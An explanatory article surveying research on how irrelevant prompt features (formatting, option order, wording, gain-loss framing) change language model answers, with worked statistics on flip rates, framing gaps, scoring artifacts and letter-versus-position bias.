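# Framing effects, prompt-format sensitivity and bias-like behavior in language models

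## What does it mean for an irrelevant feature of a prompt to change a model's answer?

A language model's answer depends on the question it is asked, and often also on features of the prompt that give no reason to prefer one answer over another, such as the order of the options, the placement of line breaks, or whether an outcome is described as lives saved or lives lost. Psychologists have documented similar effects in people for decades. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that many people reverse a choice between two options when the description of the outcomes changes from gains to losses. Researchers have since run many of the psychologists' experiments on language models and added tests of layout and punctuation. The results bear on how far people can trust a model's test scores or advice, and on the philosophical question of whether a system that such features can influence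 responds to reasons at all.

*The Assistant's Ideal Self* (Yazan, 2026) provides a simple case. Yazan showed four models pairs of qualities, such as honesty and pride, and asked which one a future update should improve. The prompt listed one quality as A and the other as B and asked for the letter only. Each model saw all 496 pairs in both orders, with reasoning turned off. A model with a settled preference for honesty should answer A when honesty comes first and B when it comes second. Reversing the order changed the quality chosen on 46.2% of the pairs for Claude Sonnet 5, 43.8% for Qwen3.8-27B, 19.8% for Gemma4-31B and 18.8% for GPT-5.6-Terra.

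### How a prompt produces an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the tokens so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next one. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give a toy example from customer service with four possible next tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, deny the request. The scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The conversion rule is

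p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where z_i is the score of token i and T is a setting called temperature. At T = 1 the probabilities come to 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%. The software can then take the most probable token every time, or it can draw one at random according to the probabilities, in which case the same prompt leads to something other than looking up the order in more than a third of runs. A lower temperature sharpens the distribution (86.9% for the first token at T = 0.5) and a higher one flattens it (45.3% at T = 2). The chosen token joins the text, and the calculation starts again for the next.

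The scores depend on the whole prompt, so the order of the options, a capital letter or a stray space can change them. How that change affects the answer depends on how the software picks the token. If it always picks the most probable token, a drop from 51% to 49% for one of two options changes the answer, but a drop from 95% to 85% does not. If it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, both drops affect only how often each answer appears.

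After initial training on large amounts of text, a model continues a prompt roughly as a document of that kind would continue. Instruction training then adjusts the model to answer requests, so that when a question is followed by two lettered options, it chooses one instead of adding a third. Reasoning models are also trained or instructed to write out intermediate steps before they answer. The model computes its answer from both the prompt and these steps, so a cue in the prompt can affect the answer directly or through the steps.

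### Which cues count as irrelevant

An irrelevant cue is a feature of a prompt or setting that gives no good reason for one answer over another. A meaning-preserving change is a change to the prompt that leaves the question, the facts and the options the same. The cues that researchers vary fall into five groups:

- Format: layout, punctuation, labels and templates. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, treated two formats as equivalent only if both had the same field names in the same arrangement. They could differ in separators, spacing, capitals and the style of numbering.
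- Order: the sequence of the answer options, or of solved examples that come before the question.
- Equivalent wording: paraphrases, gain and loss descriptions of one outcome, and pairs such as "should" and "should not" with the answer reversed to match.
- Uninformative numbers: a figure that comes before a request for an estimate and has no bearing on it.
- Defaults and highlighting: marking one option as preselected, or making it more prominent. In people these are common nudges, changes in presentation that shift choices without removing options or altering incentives. According to *The effect of nudges on autonomy in hypothetical and real life settings*, the people who make the decisions do not themselves regard such influences as meaningful.

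Putting a cue on this list takes judgment, which can be wrong. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, asked models whether they agreed that someone should take an action and, in separate prompts, whether they agreed that the person should not. They scored disagreement with "should not" as support for the action. But someone who thinks the action is optional can consistently disagree with both statements, so the scoring itself may create some of the measured inconsistency.

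A cue can also carry information about the speaker without changing the facts stated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of a surgeon who can describe an operation as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate. The two figures are equivalent, but a patient might take the first as a sign that the surgeon favors operating. The philosopher Neil Levy argued in *Nudges in a post-truth world* (2017) that mechanisms for weighing testimony by its source are very plausibly part of reasoning. If so, a listener who notices such a sign is not being careless. People can draw similar inferences from defaults and numbers, since speakers tend to preselect options they recommend and mention figures that matter. It is harder to see what an extra space between two words could convey about anyone's opinion. "Irrelevant" therefore means irrelevant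 to the question as written, even if a reader might infer something from how it was phrased.

### Telling a cue's effect from chance

Some of the changed answers in Yazan's experiment may have nothing to do with order. Each model saw each order of a pair once per version of the question, and a model that samples its answers at random can give different answers to the same prompt. Yazan also computed a position score, which helps distinguish order effects from chance by measuring the direction of the changes. The score is 0 when an option's place makes no difference and 1 when a model always picks the same place. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.45 and Qwen3.8-27B 0.36, far more than chance would produce over so many pairs. GPT-5.6-Terra scored 0.07 because its changes mostly canceled out. This is consistent with chance variation, but also with a preference for the first place on some pairs and the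 second on others.

Comparing single runs can make a model with an order effect look more consistent than a model without one. Suppose two models are asked to choose between a train and a bus. Model X picks the train in 60% of runs whichever option comes first, so it has no order effect. If it is run once in each order, its two answers will still differ 48% of the time (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6). Model Y picks the train in 80% of runs when the train comes first and in 60% when it comes second, an order effect of 20 percentage points. In the same test, its two answers will differ 44% of the time (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6).

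Repeated runs correct this. In 100 runs per order, Model X picks the train about 60 times either way, while Model Y picks it about 80 times when it is listed first and about 60 times when it is not. To tell whether Model Y's difference is more than luck, a tester needs to know how much two batches of the unchanged prompt differ. For Model Y, two batches of 100 with the train first typically differ by five or six picks, so a difference of 20 stands out. Two batches of ten typically differ by almost two picks, which is about as large as the two-pick effect expected at that size.

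*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) extended the idea to free text. The method samples equal numbers of answers to the original and changed prompts. It scores how similar the original answers are to one another and how similar they are to the answers from the changed prompt, then measures the distance between the two sets of scores. Next, it shuffles all the answers between the two groups many times, recomputing the distance each time. If shuffling rarely produces a distance as large as the observed one, chance is a poor explanation for the observed distance.

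Setting the temperature to zero, so that the software takes the most probable token, does not remove all the variation. Hydari and Iqbal note that the probabilities can still shift slightly because of small numerical differences in the computation and the other requests a server is processing at the same time. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found these shifts negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8, where the choice was close. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), exact repeats at temperature zero gave a distinct text in about 24% of runs of GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024. Slight changes to the prompt raised the figure to 57%. Both figures count any difference in the text, even when the answer stays the same.

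Background variation depends heavily on the task. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three hosted models on tool calls, the structured commands a model sends to other software. Rerunning identical prompts changed the result on only 0.7%, 2.0% and 2.7% of the test items, and surface changes to the prompt had a larger effect. On creative tasks, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributed 10 to 34% of the variance in outputs to variation within the same model.

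Repeats should also come from the same period as the test. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) notes that a model's output distribution may shift over time even when the version, settings and prompt stay fixed. To address this, *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) repeated 50 unchanged prompts 30 times within one day and interleaved the runs. It used GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each at two levels of reasoning effort.

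A claim about one particular cue needs a further control, because almost any edit may change a model's answers a little. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they only paraphrased a sentence, it changed its answer on 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable share, so the 14.9% alone is not evidence of sensitivity to gender. When they reanalyzed an earlier medical study with this kind of baseline, only 5 of 120 tests still showed a significant effect. If the cue is an added line, the natural control is the same prompt without it. Huang and Zhang (2026) used that control in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* to measure how models respond when a user pushes back against an answer.

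### Flip rate and framing gap

The flip rate is the share of items on which the answer changes when only an irrelevant cue changes. When the cue is option order, an answer changes only if its content changes, regardless of its letter. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) rotates the options of each question until every option has been in every position once. If the options are Paris, Rome, Oslo and Cairo, a model that answers "A" under all four rotations has chosen four different cities, and the item counts as a flip. The item does not count as a flip if the model answers "Oslo" every time, even if Oslo is wrong.

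Flip rates from different papers are not always comparable. Testing more orderings gives an answer more chances to change, so a rate over four rotations can only equal or exceed the rate over two of those four. Papers also define the term differently. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) uses "prediction flip rate" for how often a right answer becomes wrong under paraphrase, and how often a wrong one becomes right. A plain flip rate does not separate the two, and Huang and Zhang object that it counts a model that corrects itself the same as one that gives in. Yang and colleagues point out that it also misses changes in probability that don't change the answer.

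The framing gap is the percentage choosing an option under one wording minus the percentage choosing it under the other, so its sign shows the direction of the change. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, offered models a safe option and a gamble. They worded the safe option either as a gain (200 of 600 people "are saved for certain") or as a loss (400 "will die for certain"). Across their four scenarios, GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, chose the safe option in 100% of runs under gain wording and 38% under loss wording, a gap of 62 percentage points. They ran every version 30 times and randomized whether the safe option was A or B, so that a preference for one letter would not be mistaken for a framing effect.

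Wording can affect a model's answers even when the framing gap is near zero. If its answers to 20 of 100 questions switch from the safe option to the gamble and its answers to another 20 switch the other way, the framing gap is zero but the flip rate is 40%.

### Reasons, and influence that goes around them

Rational agency is the capacity to form aims and to choose and act in light of reasons. A reason is a consideration that counts for or against a belief or an action, as rain counts in favor of taking an umbrella. Reasons-responsiveness is the capacity to change a belief or choice as the considerations for and against it change. *Against Coercion* (2026) takes this notion from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Reasons-responsiveness comes in degrees, and on this account a weakly responsive agent need not always find the best action. Researchers can test for it directly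 by changing the reasons and checking whether the choice changes accordingly, whereas in experiments with irrelevant cues they keep the reasons fixed and check whether the choice still changes.

An influence engages reason when it works through a person's capacity to respond to reasons, and bypasses reason when it does not. An employer who wants staff to save more for retirement could engage their reason by showing them how compound interest builds up. The employer could also make a higher contribution the default on the form, which critics of nudging say bypasses their reason. The line is hard to draw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that hardly any everyday influence counts as bypassing if the model case is subliminal advertising as popularly imagined, which acts with no input from deliberation at all. Framing effects can meet a looser standard, which requires only that the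 influence escape conscious attention.

There are two rival readings of the evidence on language models. On the first, prompts often affect models mechanically, meaning that a cue changes the output although it is not a reason for the new output and the model does not treat it as a sign of one. Keshet (2026) goes further in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, holding that a model operates entirely through probabilistic mappings learned from data and that reasons do not guide its outputs. On the second reading, such biases cannot by themselves rule out rational agency in a model, because people show similar biases and are still rational agents. *Against Coercion* holds that current language models arguably already respond to reasons to some degree. Levy (2019), writing about people in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, denies that even nudges bypass reasoning and argues that well-designed ones present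 reasons to mechanisms that exist to respond to them.

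## How much do formatting and wording alone change a model's answers?

Format sensitivity is how much a model's answers or scores change when only the prompt's format changes. Researchers measure it by putting the same test questions into several formats and comparing the scores. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues found that the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from that year, could differ by up to 76 percentage points between equivalent formats. Later work traced much of the reported sensitivity to how researchers scored the answers. The average scores of newer models usually change far less, but their individual answers still change more often than one would expect from the averages.

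### Separators, spaces and capitals

Sclar and colleagues wrote a small grammar to generate prompt formats. Each field of a prompt has a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. The grammar lists the variants allowed for each part and excludes combinations that people would be unlikely to write. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they drew 10 equivalent formats at random. Each prompt also included one or five solved examples before the question, called few-shot examples, which stayed the same in every format. The spread for a task is the accuracy under the best format minus the accuracy under the worst.

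The median spread between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points across the LLaMA-2 and Falcon models, so the 76-point gap was an extreme case. Adding formats to a comparison can widen the spread but never narrow it. For GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-70B, the formats came from a pool of 320. The search tried formats on small batches of questions and ran most of its tests on those that looked best, then did the same for the worst. The median spread was 6.4 points for GPT-3.5, with a maximum of 56, and 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B.

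Some of the largest gaps came from a single edit:

- Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%.
- Adding a space after a double colon raised it from 7.6% to 63.8%.
- Labeling two sentences A and B instead of I and II raised it from 36.0% to 61.4%.
- Writing "comment" and "answer" in lower case instead of capitals raised it from 61.4% to 71.4%.

Each of these comes from a different task, and most single edits did much less. Depending on the scoring method, 11% or 24% of single edits moved accuracy by at least five points. There was also no general rule for choosing a good format. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points in one format, it trailed by at least two points in another about 14% of the time. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports that He et al. (2024) compared plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML on GPT-3.5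 and GPT-4 and also found no format that was best everywhere, though more capable models were less sensitive to format.

### Instructions with the wrong meaning

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, changed the meaning of the instruction and checked whether performance fell. The task was to decide whether one passage implies another. Some templates gave a proper instruction, such as "Are we justified in saying that". Others asked an unrelated question, such as whether the passage was sports news, or inserted an irrelevant sentence about boiling bonito flakes. The rest had no instruction.

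The study tested ALBERT, T5, T0 and GPT-3, all released by 2021. Most of these models were trained further on 4 to 256 examples in the template under test, while GPT-3 was given examples in the prompt. With examples, irrelevant sentences worked about as well as proper instructions in every model. Misleading questions gave mixed results, and templates with no instruction usually did far worse. Without examples, only T0++, a version of T0 with broader instruction training, showed significant differences between proper instructions and every other kind. Even so, it scored 78% when the prompt asked whether the second passage was grammatically correct, the same as with a proper instruction. All the passages were grammatical, so a model that answered the question as asked would have said yes every time and scored 52.7%.

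The answer words affected accuracy more than the instructions did. After 32 examples, ALBERT's median accuracy was 22.2 points lower when "no" meant the first passage implied the second and "yes" meant it did not. Webson and Pavlick concluded that the results cast major doubt on whether models understand instructions the way people do.

This conclusion relied on the assumption that people would do badly with irrelevant instructions. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023) tested the assumption on several hundred online participants and found it false. People who saw two passages with an irrelevant sentence between them mostly judged whether the first implied the second, as the models did. When the instructions were misleading, people did the task they were given, while T0++, Flan-T5 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 tended to judge implication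 anyway. GPT-4 was closer to people, although its results varied widely between instructions. Good performance under an irrelevant instruction is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores meaning, and failure to follow a clear but unexpected instruction is better evidence.

### Sensitivity created by scoring

A program can score a multiple-choice question by comparing the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token and counting the most probable letter as the model's answer. That letter may differ from the answer the model would write if the template leads the model to begin with words such as "The correct option is". None of the four letters is then a likely next token, so their ranking is a poor guide to the option the model would go on to name.

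In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 templates that varied the wording of the instruction and the format of the answer. The models were LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Ministral-8B, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Besides the usual automatic scoring, they had a judge model compare each written response with the correct answer.

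When scored by the probabilities of the answer options, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Random guessing among four options would get about 0.25. When the judge scored the answers, the standard deviation was 0.005. (The paper also gives a judge-scored range of 0.17, but 12 values with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 0.035, so the range is probably a misprint.) Judge scoring also made the rankings of the four open models more stable, raising the average correlation between rankings under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

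On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, an automatic scorer that could recognize equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge model's, so a judge model is not the only remedy. The objection applies to crude scoring in general and is directly relevant to the 2023 results. Sclar and colleagues mostly compared the probabilities of the valid answers, but for GPT-3.5 they checked whether the response began with the expected text, which can also miss a correct answer phrased differently. Hua and colleagues tested later models, however, so their work does not establish how much of the 76-point gap came from scoring.

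### Changed answers behind stable averages

Hua and colleagues also asked people to grade one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Gemma-2 answered the three multiple-choice sets and GPT-4.1-mini the other three. For 73% of the questions, the model was either right under every template or wrong under every template. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult graduate-level science questions, Gemma-2's correctness was the same across templates for only 52%.

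Such changes can be invisible in the average. Suppose a model answers 100 questions under 12 templates:

- It gets 60 questions right under every template and 13 wrong under every template.
- It gets each of the other 27 right under eight templates and wrong under four. That makes 108 wrong answers (27 × 4).
- If these errors fall evenly, each template has nine of them, which leaves 18 of the 27 questions right.

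The model scores 78% (60 + 18) under every template, so the standard deviation is zero. But whether it answers correctly depends on the template for 27 of the 100 questions. This count excludes questions where the template only changes which wrong answer the model gives.

*Same Question, Different Answers* found this pattern with paraphrased questions on 13 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and six sizes of Qwen 3. The models always chose the most probable next token, which removes most random variation. Paraphrasing usually changed average accuracy by no more than about five points, but for up to 23% of questions, the result under the original wording differed from the most common result across the wordings.

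Paraphrases test sensitivity to wording only if they keep the question's meaning. In that experiment, two automatic checks removed paraphrases that had drifted in meaning, and human annotators agreed that 92 to 98% of a sample asked exactly the same thing. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues, 2025) contains a less convincing example. LLaMA 3.1 correctly answered "Khartoum" when asked to name the city where the Blue and White Niles meet. When asked for the "geographical location" instead, it answered "Sudan's confluence", which the researchers counted as wrong. The new question no longer asks for a city, so the vaguer answer is partly a response to a change in meaning.

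### Tests on models from 2026

Newer models show the same contrast between averages and individual answers. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) placed about 10,000 tokens of invented words before each question, leaving the question's own format and wording unchanged. They ran every question 20 times without the added text and 20 times with it, spread over ten different texts. They turned reasoning off or, in models that don't allow that, used the lowest setting.

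For each question, they subtracted the share of correct answers without the added text from the share with it. The average of these differences is the change in accuracy, in which gains and losses cancel out. The average of their absolute values is the typical change per question. They also averaged the drop among the worst-affected tenth of questions. Chance alone would make the last two figures positive, so they estimated its contribution from the runs without added text and subtracted it. The table gives results for four models on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, with all changes in percentage points.

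| Model | Accuracy without added text | Change in accuracy | Average change per question | Average drop in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

The affected questions differed from model to model, with an average correlation between models of 0.00 on this benchmark. The ambiguity of a question did not predict the changes. Changes were somewhat larger on questions where the model's answers already varied between runs, perhaps because a small shift in probability can change the answer when the choice is close.

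The size of the effect also depends on how much work a rewording adds for the model. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) used problems about which items are in front of or behind others. Shuffling the premises changed the accuracy of the GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Fully rewriting them, with changes such as "A is in front of B" to "B is behind A", lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 points for GPT-5. The rewritten premises state the same facts, but combining them may take an extra step, so accuracy may have dropped partly because the problems became harder.

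The effect can almost disappear on easier material. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), frontier models answered 97 to 99% of questions from the American law school admission test correctly, and their scores hardly changed whether they received no additional prompt, an instruction to act as an expert, or a fixed answer format. However, scores this high leave little room for change, since a model that scores 98% under two prompts can differ in correctness on at most 4% of the questions. Typing errors did more damage in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), where simulated keyboard mistakes lowered GPT-5.4's score in thinking mode by an average of 14.7 points.

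Open-ended requests leave more room for wording to affect the answer. *AlienBench* (2026) asked models to invent an extraterrestrial creature and scored the novelty of their answers to an original prompt and five rewordings. One rewording raised the average score of all four models tested, from 4.26 to 6.57 for Claude Opus 5.5, from 3.07 to 4.10 for GPT-6 Astra, from 2.16 to 3.43 for GPT-6 Luna and from 3.20 to 5.40 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. But that rewording asked for an "organism", a word that covers plants and microbes more readily than "creature" does. Each model also gave only ten responses per rewording. The result shows that word choice can affect current models' creative work, but it doesn't establish that rewording has an effect when the meaning stays the same.

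### Separating purpose from wording

A model that gave the same answer to everything would pass any test of consistency. Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*, therefore measured two things together: how much answers change when the request changes, and how much they change when only the wording does. For numerical answers, they split the total variance into three parts:

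Var(v) = Var(E[v | I]) + E[Var(E[v | p] | I)] + E[Var(v | p)]

Here v is the number in the answer, I is the purpose of the request and p is the prompt. The first term measures how much the average answer varies between purposes. The second measures how much it varies between wordings of the same purpose. The third measures how much individual answers vary across repeated runs of the same prompt. Dividing each term by the total gives three shares that add up to 100%.

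One study asked models 15 questions, including how many 10-foot trucks someone should rent to move a given number of boxes. The truck question was tested with 150, 500 and 1,000 boxes and in 50 wordings, produced by translating it through two other languages and back into English. Each model answered every prompt 50 times, giving 7,500 answers per model. For Llama 3.3 70B, the number of boxes accounted for 80.5% of the variance, wording for 2.3% and the remainder for 17.3%. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the shares were 2.4%, 4.8% and 92.8%. The smaller model's low wording share doesn't show that it was reliable, because its answers varied widely under a single prompt and hardly depended on the number of boxes, which is the main reason to rent more trucks.

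Results differed between questions as well as models. For Llama 3.3 70B, the amount of the drug prednisone explained 94.7% of the variance in estimates of how long a supply would last, and wording explained 0.6%. For Gemma 3 27B, wording explained 37.9% of the variance in estimates of travel time to Sydney, and the traveler's home city explained 1.1%. Larger models generally had a higher purpose share, but also a slightly higher wording share. The shares also depend on the chosen purposes. If the truck question had used 490, 500 and 510 boxes, the purpose share would have been smaller even for a model that calculated perfectly.

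### Why equivalent prompts can lead to different answers

A model does not store a prompt's meaning separately from its form. Each layer of the network turns the tokens into lists of numbers called hidden states, and the probability of the next token depends on these. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, treated the model as a mathematical function of the hidden state. If two prompts have nearby states h₀ and h₁, a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve by a straight line, gives

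Δ log P ≈ g · Δh, and therefore |Δ log P| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖ (approximately)

where P is the probability of a given next token, Δh is the difference between the states and g is the gradient, which measures how steeply log P changes as the state moves. The second expression sets a ceiling: the two prompts must give similar probabilities if the states are close together or the gradient is small. If the gradient has length 0.1 and the states are 5 apart, log P can differ by up to 0.5, enough to make the token about 1.65 times as probable under one prompt as under the other.

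They measured these quantities in models of at most 4 billion parameters from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. In an image classifier they examined for comparison, pictures of the same category moved closer together through most of the layers. They concluded that language models are sensitive because the models spread equivalent prompts apart instead of clustering them. Within each model family, a higher average ceiling was associated with greater measured sensitivity.

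The comparison with the image classifier is uneven because the classifier's states were first rescaled to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 is possible only without that rescaling, and some of the growth may come from longer lists of numbers farther from zero. A high upper bound also allows a large difference in probability but doesn't mean that one occurs, and the straight-line approximation is less reliable when the states are far apart. In a further test, forcing the states to match at one layer reduced sensitivity. This confirms that the effect passes through the hidden states, but it doesn't explain why training leaves the states of equivalent prompts apart.

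Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, looked at how words combine. In "He is a green hand", the words "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner, which neither means alone. To measure such a joint effect, they masked words and recorded a score v based on the probability of the correct answer. For two words, the interaction is

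I = v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

If the four scores are 3, 1, 0.5 and 0, the interaction is 1.5. The same approach works for larger groups of words, and all the interactions add up exactly to the model's score.

They applied this to 50 open models from families including Llama, Mistral, Qwen and OLMo, using templates that differed in details such as capitals and separators. When changing the template changed the answer, about half of the strong interactions reversed direction, so that a combination of words that had favored the correct answer now counted against it. Even when the answer stayed the same, most of the strong interactions reversed, more than doubled or shrank by more than half. An answer can therefore stay the same while the contributions behind it change, if they happen to add up to a similar result. But any function of masked words can be broken down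 this way, and the method locates the changes within a prompt without explaining why a capital letter causes them.

Qin and colleagues found that sensitivity was lower in models with instruction training, in larger models and in prompts with few-shot examples, where the first example usually made the most difference. Sensitivity was higher in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, than in models that use all their parameters. Qin and colleagues suggest that a small change of template may send the same question through different parts. The reductions in sensitivity came mainly from interactions among few words, while interactions among many words remained unstable. This fits the finding by Sclar and colleagues that size, instruction training and examples do not eliminate format sensitivity. With five examples in the prompt, LLaMA-2-70B still had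 a spread of 84 points on one task, though their scoring method can exaggerate such gaps.

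## Why does the order of options or examples change what a model says?

An order effect is a change in a model's answers caused by reordering the same options or few-shot examples. Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question changes the answer mostly when the model gives its top options similar probabilities. Reordering few-shot examples could move the accuracy of GPT-3, a 2020 model, from near chance to over 90%. Models from 2025 still show smaller effects of this kind.

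### Option order and close calls

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, tested GPT-4 and its predecessor InstructGPT on five sets of questions. For each question, they looked for an order of the options that would make the model answer correctly and one that would make it answer wrongly. On a set of logic puzzles with three options, GPT-4 scored 97.3% with the most favorable orders and 84.2% with the least favorable. This gap of 13.1 points was the smallest in the study. InstructGPT had the largest gap, 74.1 points, on the same puzzles, scoring 98.7% and 24.6%.

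Shuffling the options at random would change the score much less. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka knew the right answers and chose the order separately for each question, so gains and losses could not cancel out. Their gap is in effect the share of questions a model gets right in some orders and wrong in others.

They proposed that an answer changes when the model is uncertain between its top two or three options and also favors certain positions. In support of the role of uncertainty, the gap was larger on benchmarks where the models made more errors, and many of the affected questions had options with similar meanings, such as "overpriced" and "expensive". When asked whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, the models answered yes for over 94% of the affected questions. That figure is hard to interpret without the rate for unaffected questions, which the paper doesn't give.

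Position had the most influence when one of the two leading options came first and the other last, and the least when they were next to each other. This supports the second condition. GPT-4 tended to favor the earlier of the two options, and InstructGPT the later.

Ok and colleagues tested the role of uncertainty more directly, using 41 open models whose probability for each answer letter can be read. If one question flipped and another did not, the one that flipped had the smaller probability gap between its top two options about 85% of the time. Flip rates also fell as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because a question that flips produces at least one wrong answer. If a model is 95% accurate across all four rotations of four options, at most 20% of the questions can flip (4 × 5%). But the correlation also held where this limit had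 no effect. Ok and colleagues leave open whether uncertainty causes the flips.

Results from 2026 fit the same explanation. In *Maya a1* (2026), changing the order changed Gemma4-31B's answer on 0 to 2.4% of items in three easy classification tasks, where its accuracy was at least 96.6%. The same model changed its choice on 19.8% of Yazan's pairs of personal qualities, which have no correct answer, though chance may account for some of those changes. In *Bits or permutations?* (2026), Tamba tried every order of the options on four commercial models and could detect a position preference only where accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that range, the models gave too few wrong answers to reveal a preference.

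The order of options still affects the strongest models. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) used models to pick the best of several candidate answers to questions about videos. The older Phi-3.5 chose the first option too often and the last too rarely. GPT-5.6 Sol had no measurable preference for the first option but still chose the last too rarely.

### Position or label

The first option in a list is usually also labeled A, so a model that often picks it may favor either the position or the letter. Position can affect people's choices too, and candidates can gain votes by being listed first on a ballot. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a question-answering system that chose D for 22 of 50 questions, when an even spread would be 12 or 13. Because D was always the last option, the counts could not show whether the system favored the letter or the position.

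In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the two in 20 models. They first moved every correct answer to the same letter in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. LLaMA-30B scored 68.2% with the correct answers at A and 41.2% with them at D. An instruction-trained version of Falcon-40B did the opposite, scoring 38.3% at A and 69.1% at D. Models of different sizes trained on the same data had different preferences, so the frequency of each letter in the training data cannot be the whole explanation.

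They then calculated accuracy separately for questions with the correct answer at A, B, C and D, and took the standard deviation of the four figures. For GPT-3.5 this was 5.5 points. Shuffling the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C, left it at 5.1, while removing them reduced it to 1.0. They concluded that the main cause was a preference for certain letters, because the imbalance persisted when the letters were shuffled and mostly disappeared when they were removed.

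However, removing the letters also changed how the models had to answer, which may account for some of the improvement. GPT-3.5 had to write out the chosen option in full, and for the open models the researchers compared the probabilities of the options' full texts. Position also mattered in some models, since LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B still had a pronounced imbalance without letters.

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, varied letters and positions in separate tests:

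- In the letter test, each option stayed in its place, but the letters ran from D to A instead of A to D.
- In the position test, each option kept its letter, but the lines appeared in reverse order.

Both altered prompts list the letters from D to A, so the reversed lettering cannot explain a difference between the tests. On MMLU, the letter test changed 15.9% of answers for PaLM 2, 19.0% for Gemini Pro and 24.2% for GPT-3.5. The position test changed 25.6%, 32.1% and 31.0%, respectively. Position had the larger effect in 17 of 18 comparisons for these three models. The Llama 2 models showed no consistent pattern.

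The two papers seem to disagree about GPT-3.5, but they measured different things. Wei and colleagues counted every changed answer. Zheng and colleagues measured an overall lean toward certain letters, in which changes in opposite directions cancel out. Ok and colleagues give an exact formula for a closely related measure, which applies when every option appears equally often in every position:

unevenness of letter choices = flip rate × positional skew

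The unevenness is the standard deviation of the letters' shares of all answers, and the skew is the same measure calculated only on the questions that flip. A model with a flip rate of 40% and a skew of 0.05 has the same unevenness, 0.02, as a model with a flip rate of 10% and a skew of 0.20. Moving the options can therefore change many of a model's answers even if the model has only a weak overall preference for any letter.

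Xue, Hu and colleagues offer another explanation in *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*. They suggest that models have trouble associating each letter with the text of its option, and found that the bias remained after further training on example answers. A preference for one answer word can also affect responses when there is no lettered list, as with "yes" and "no" in moral questions.

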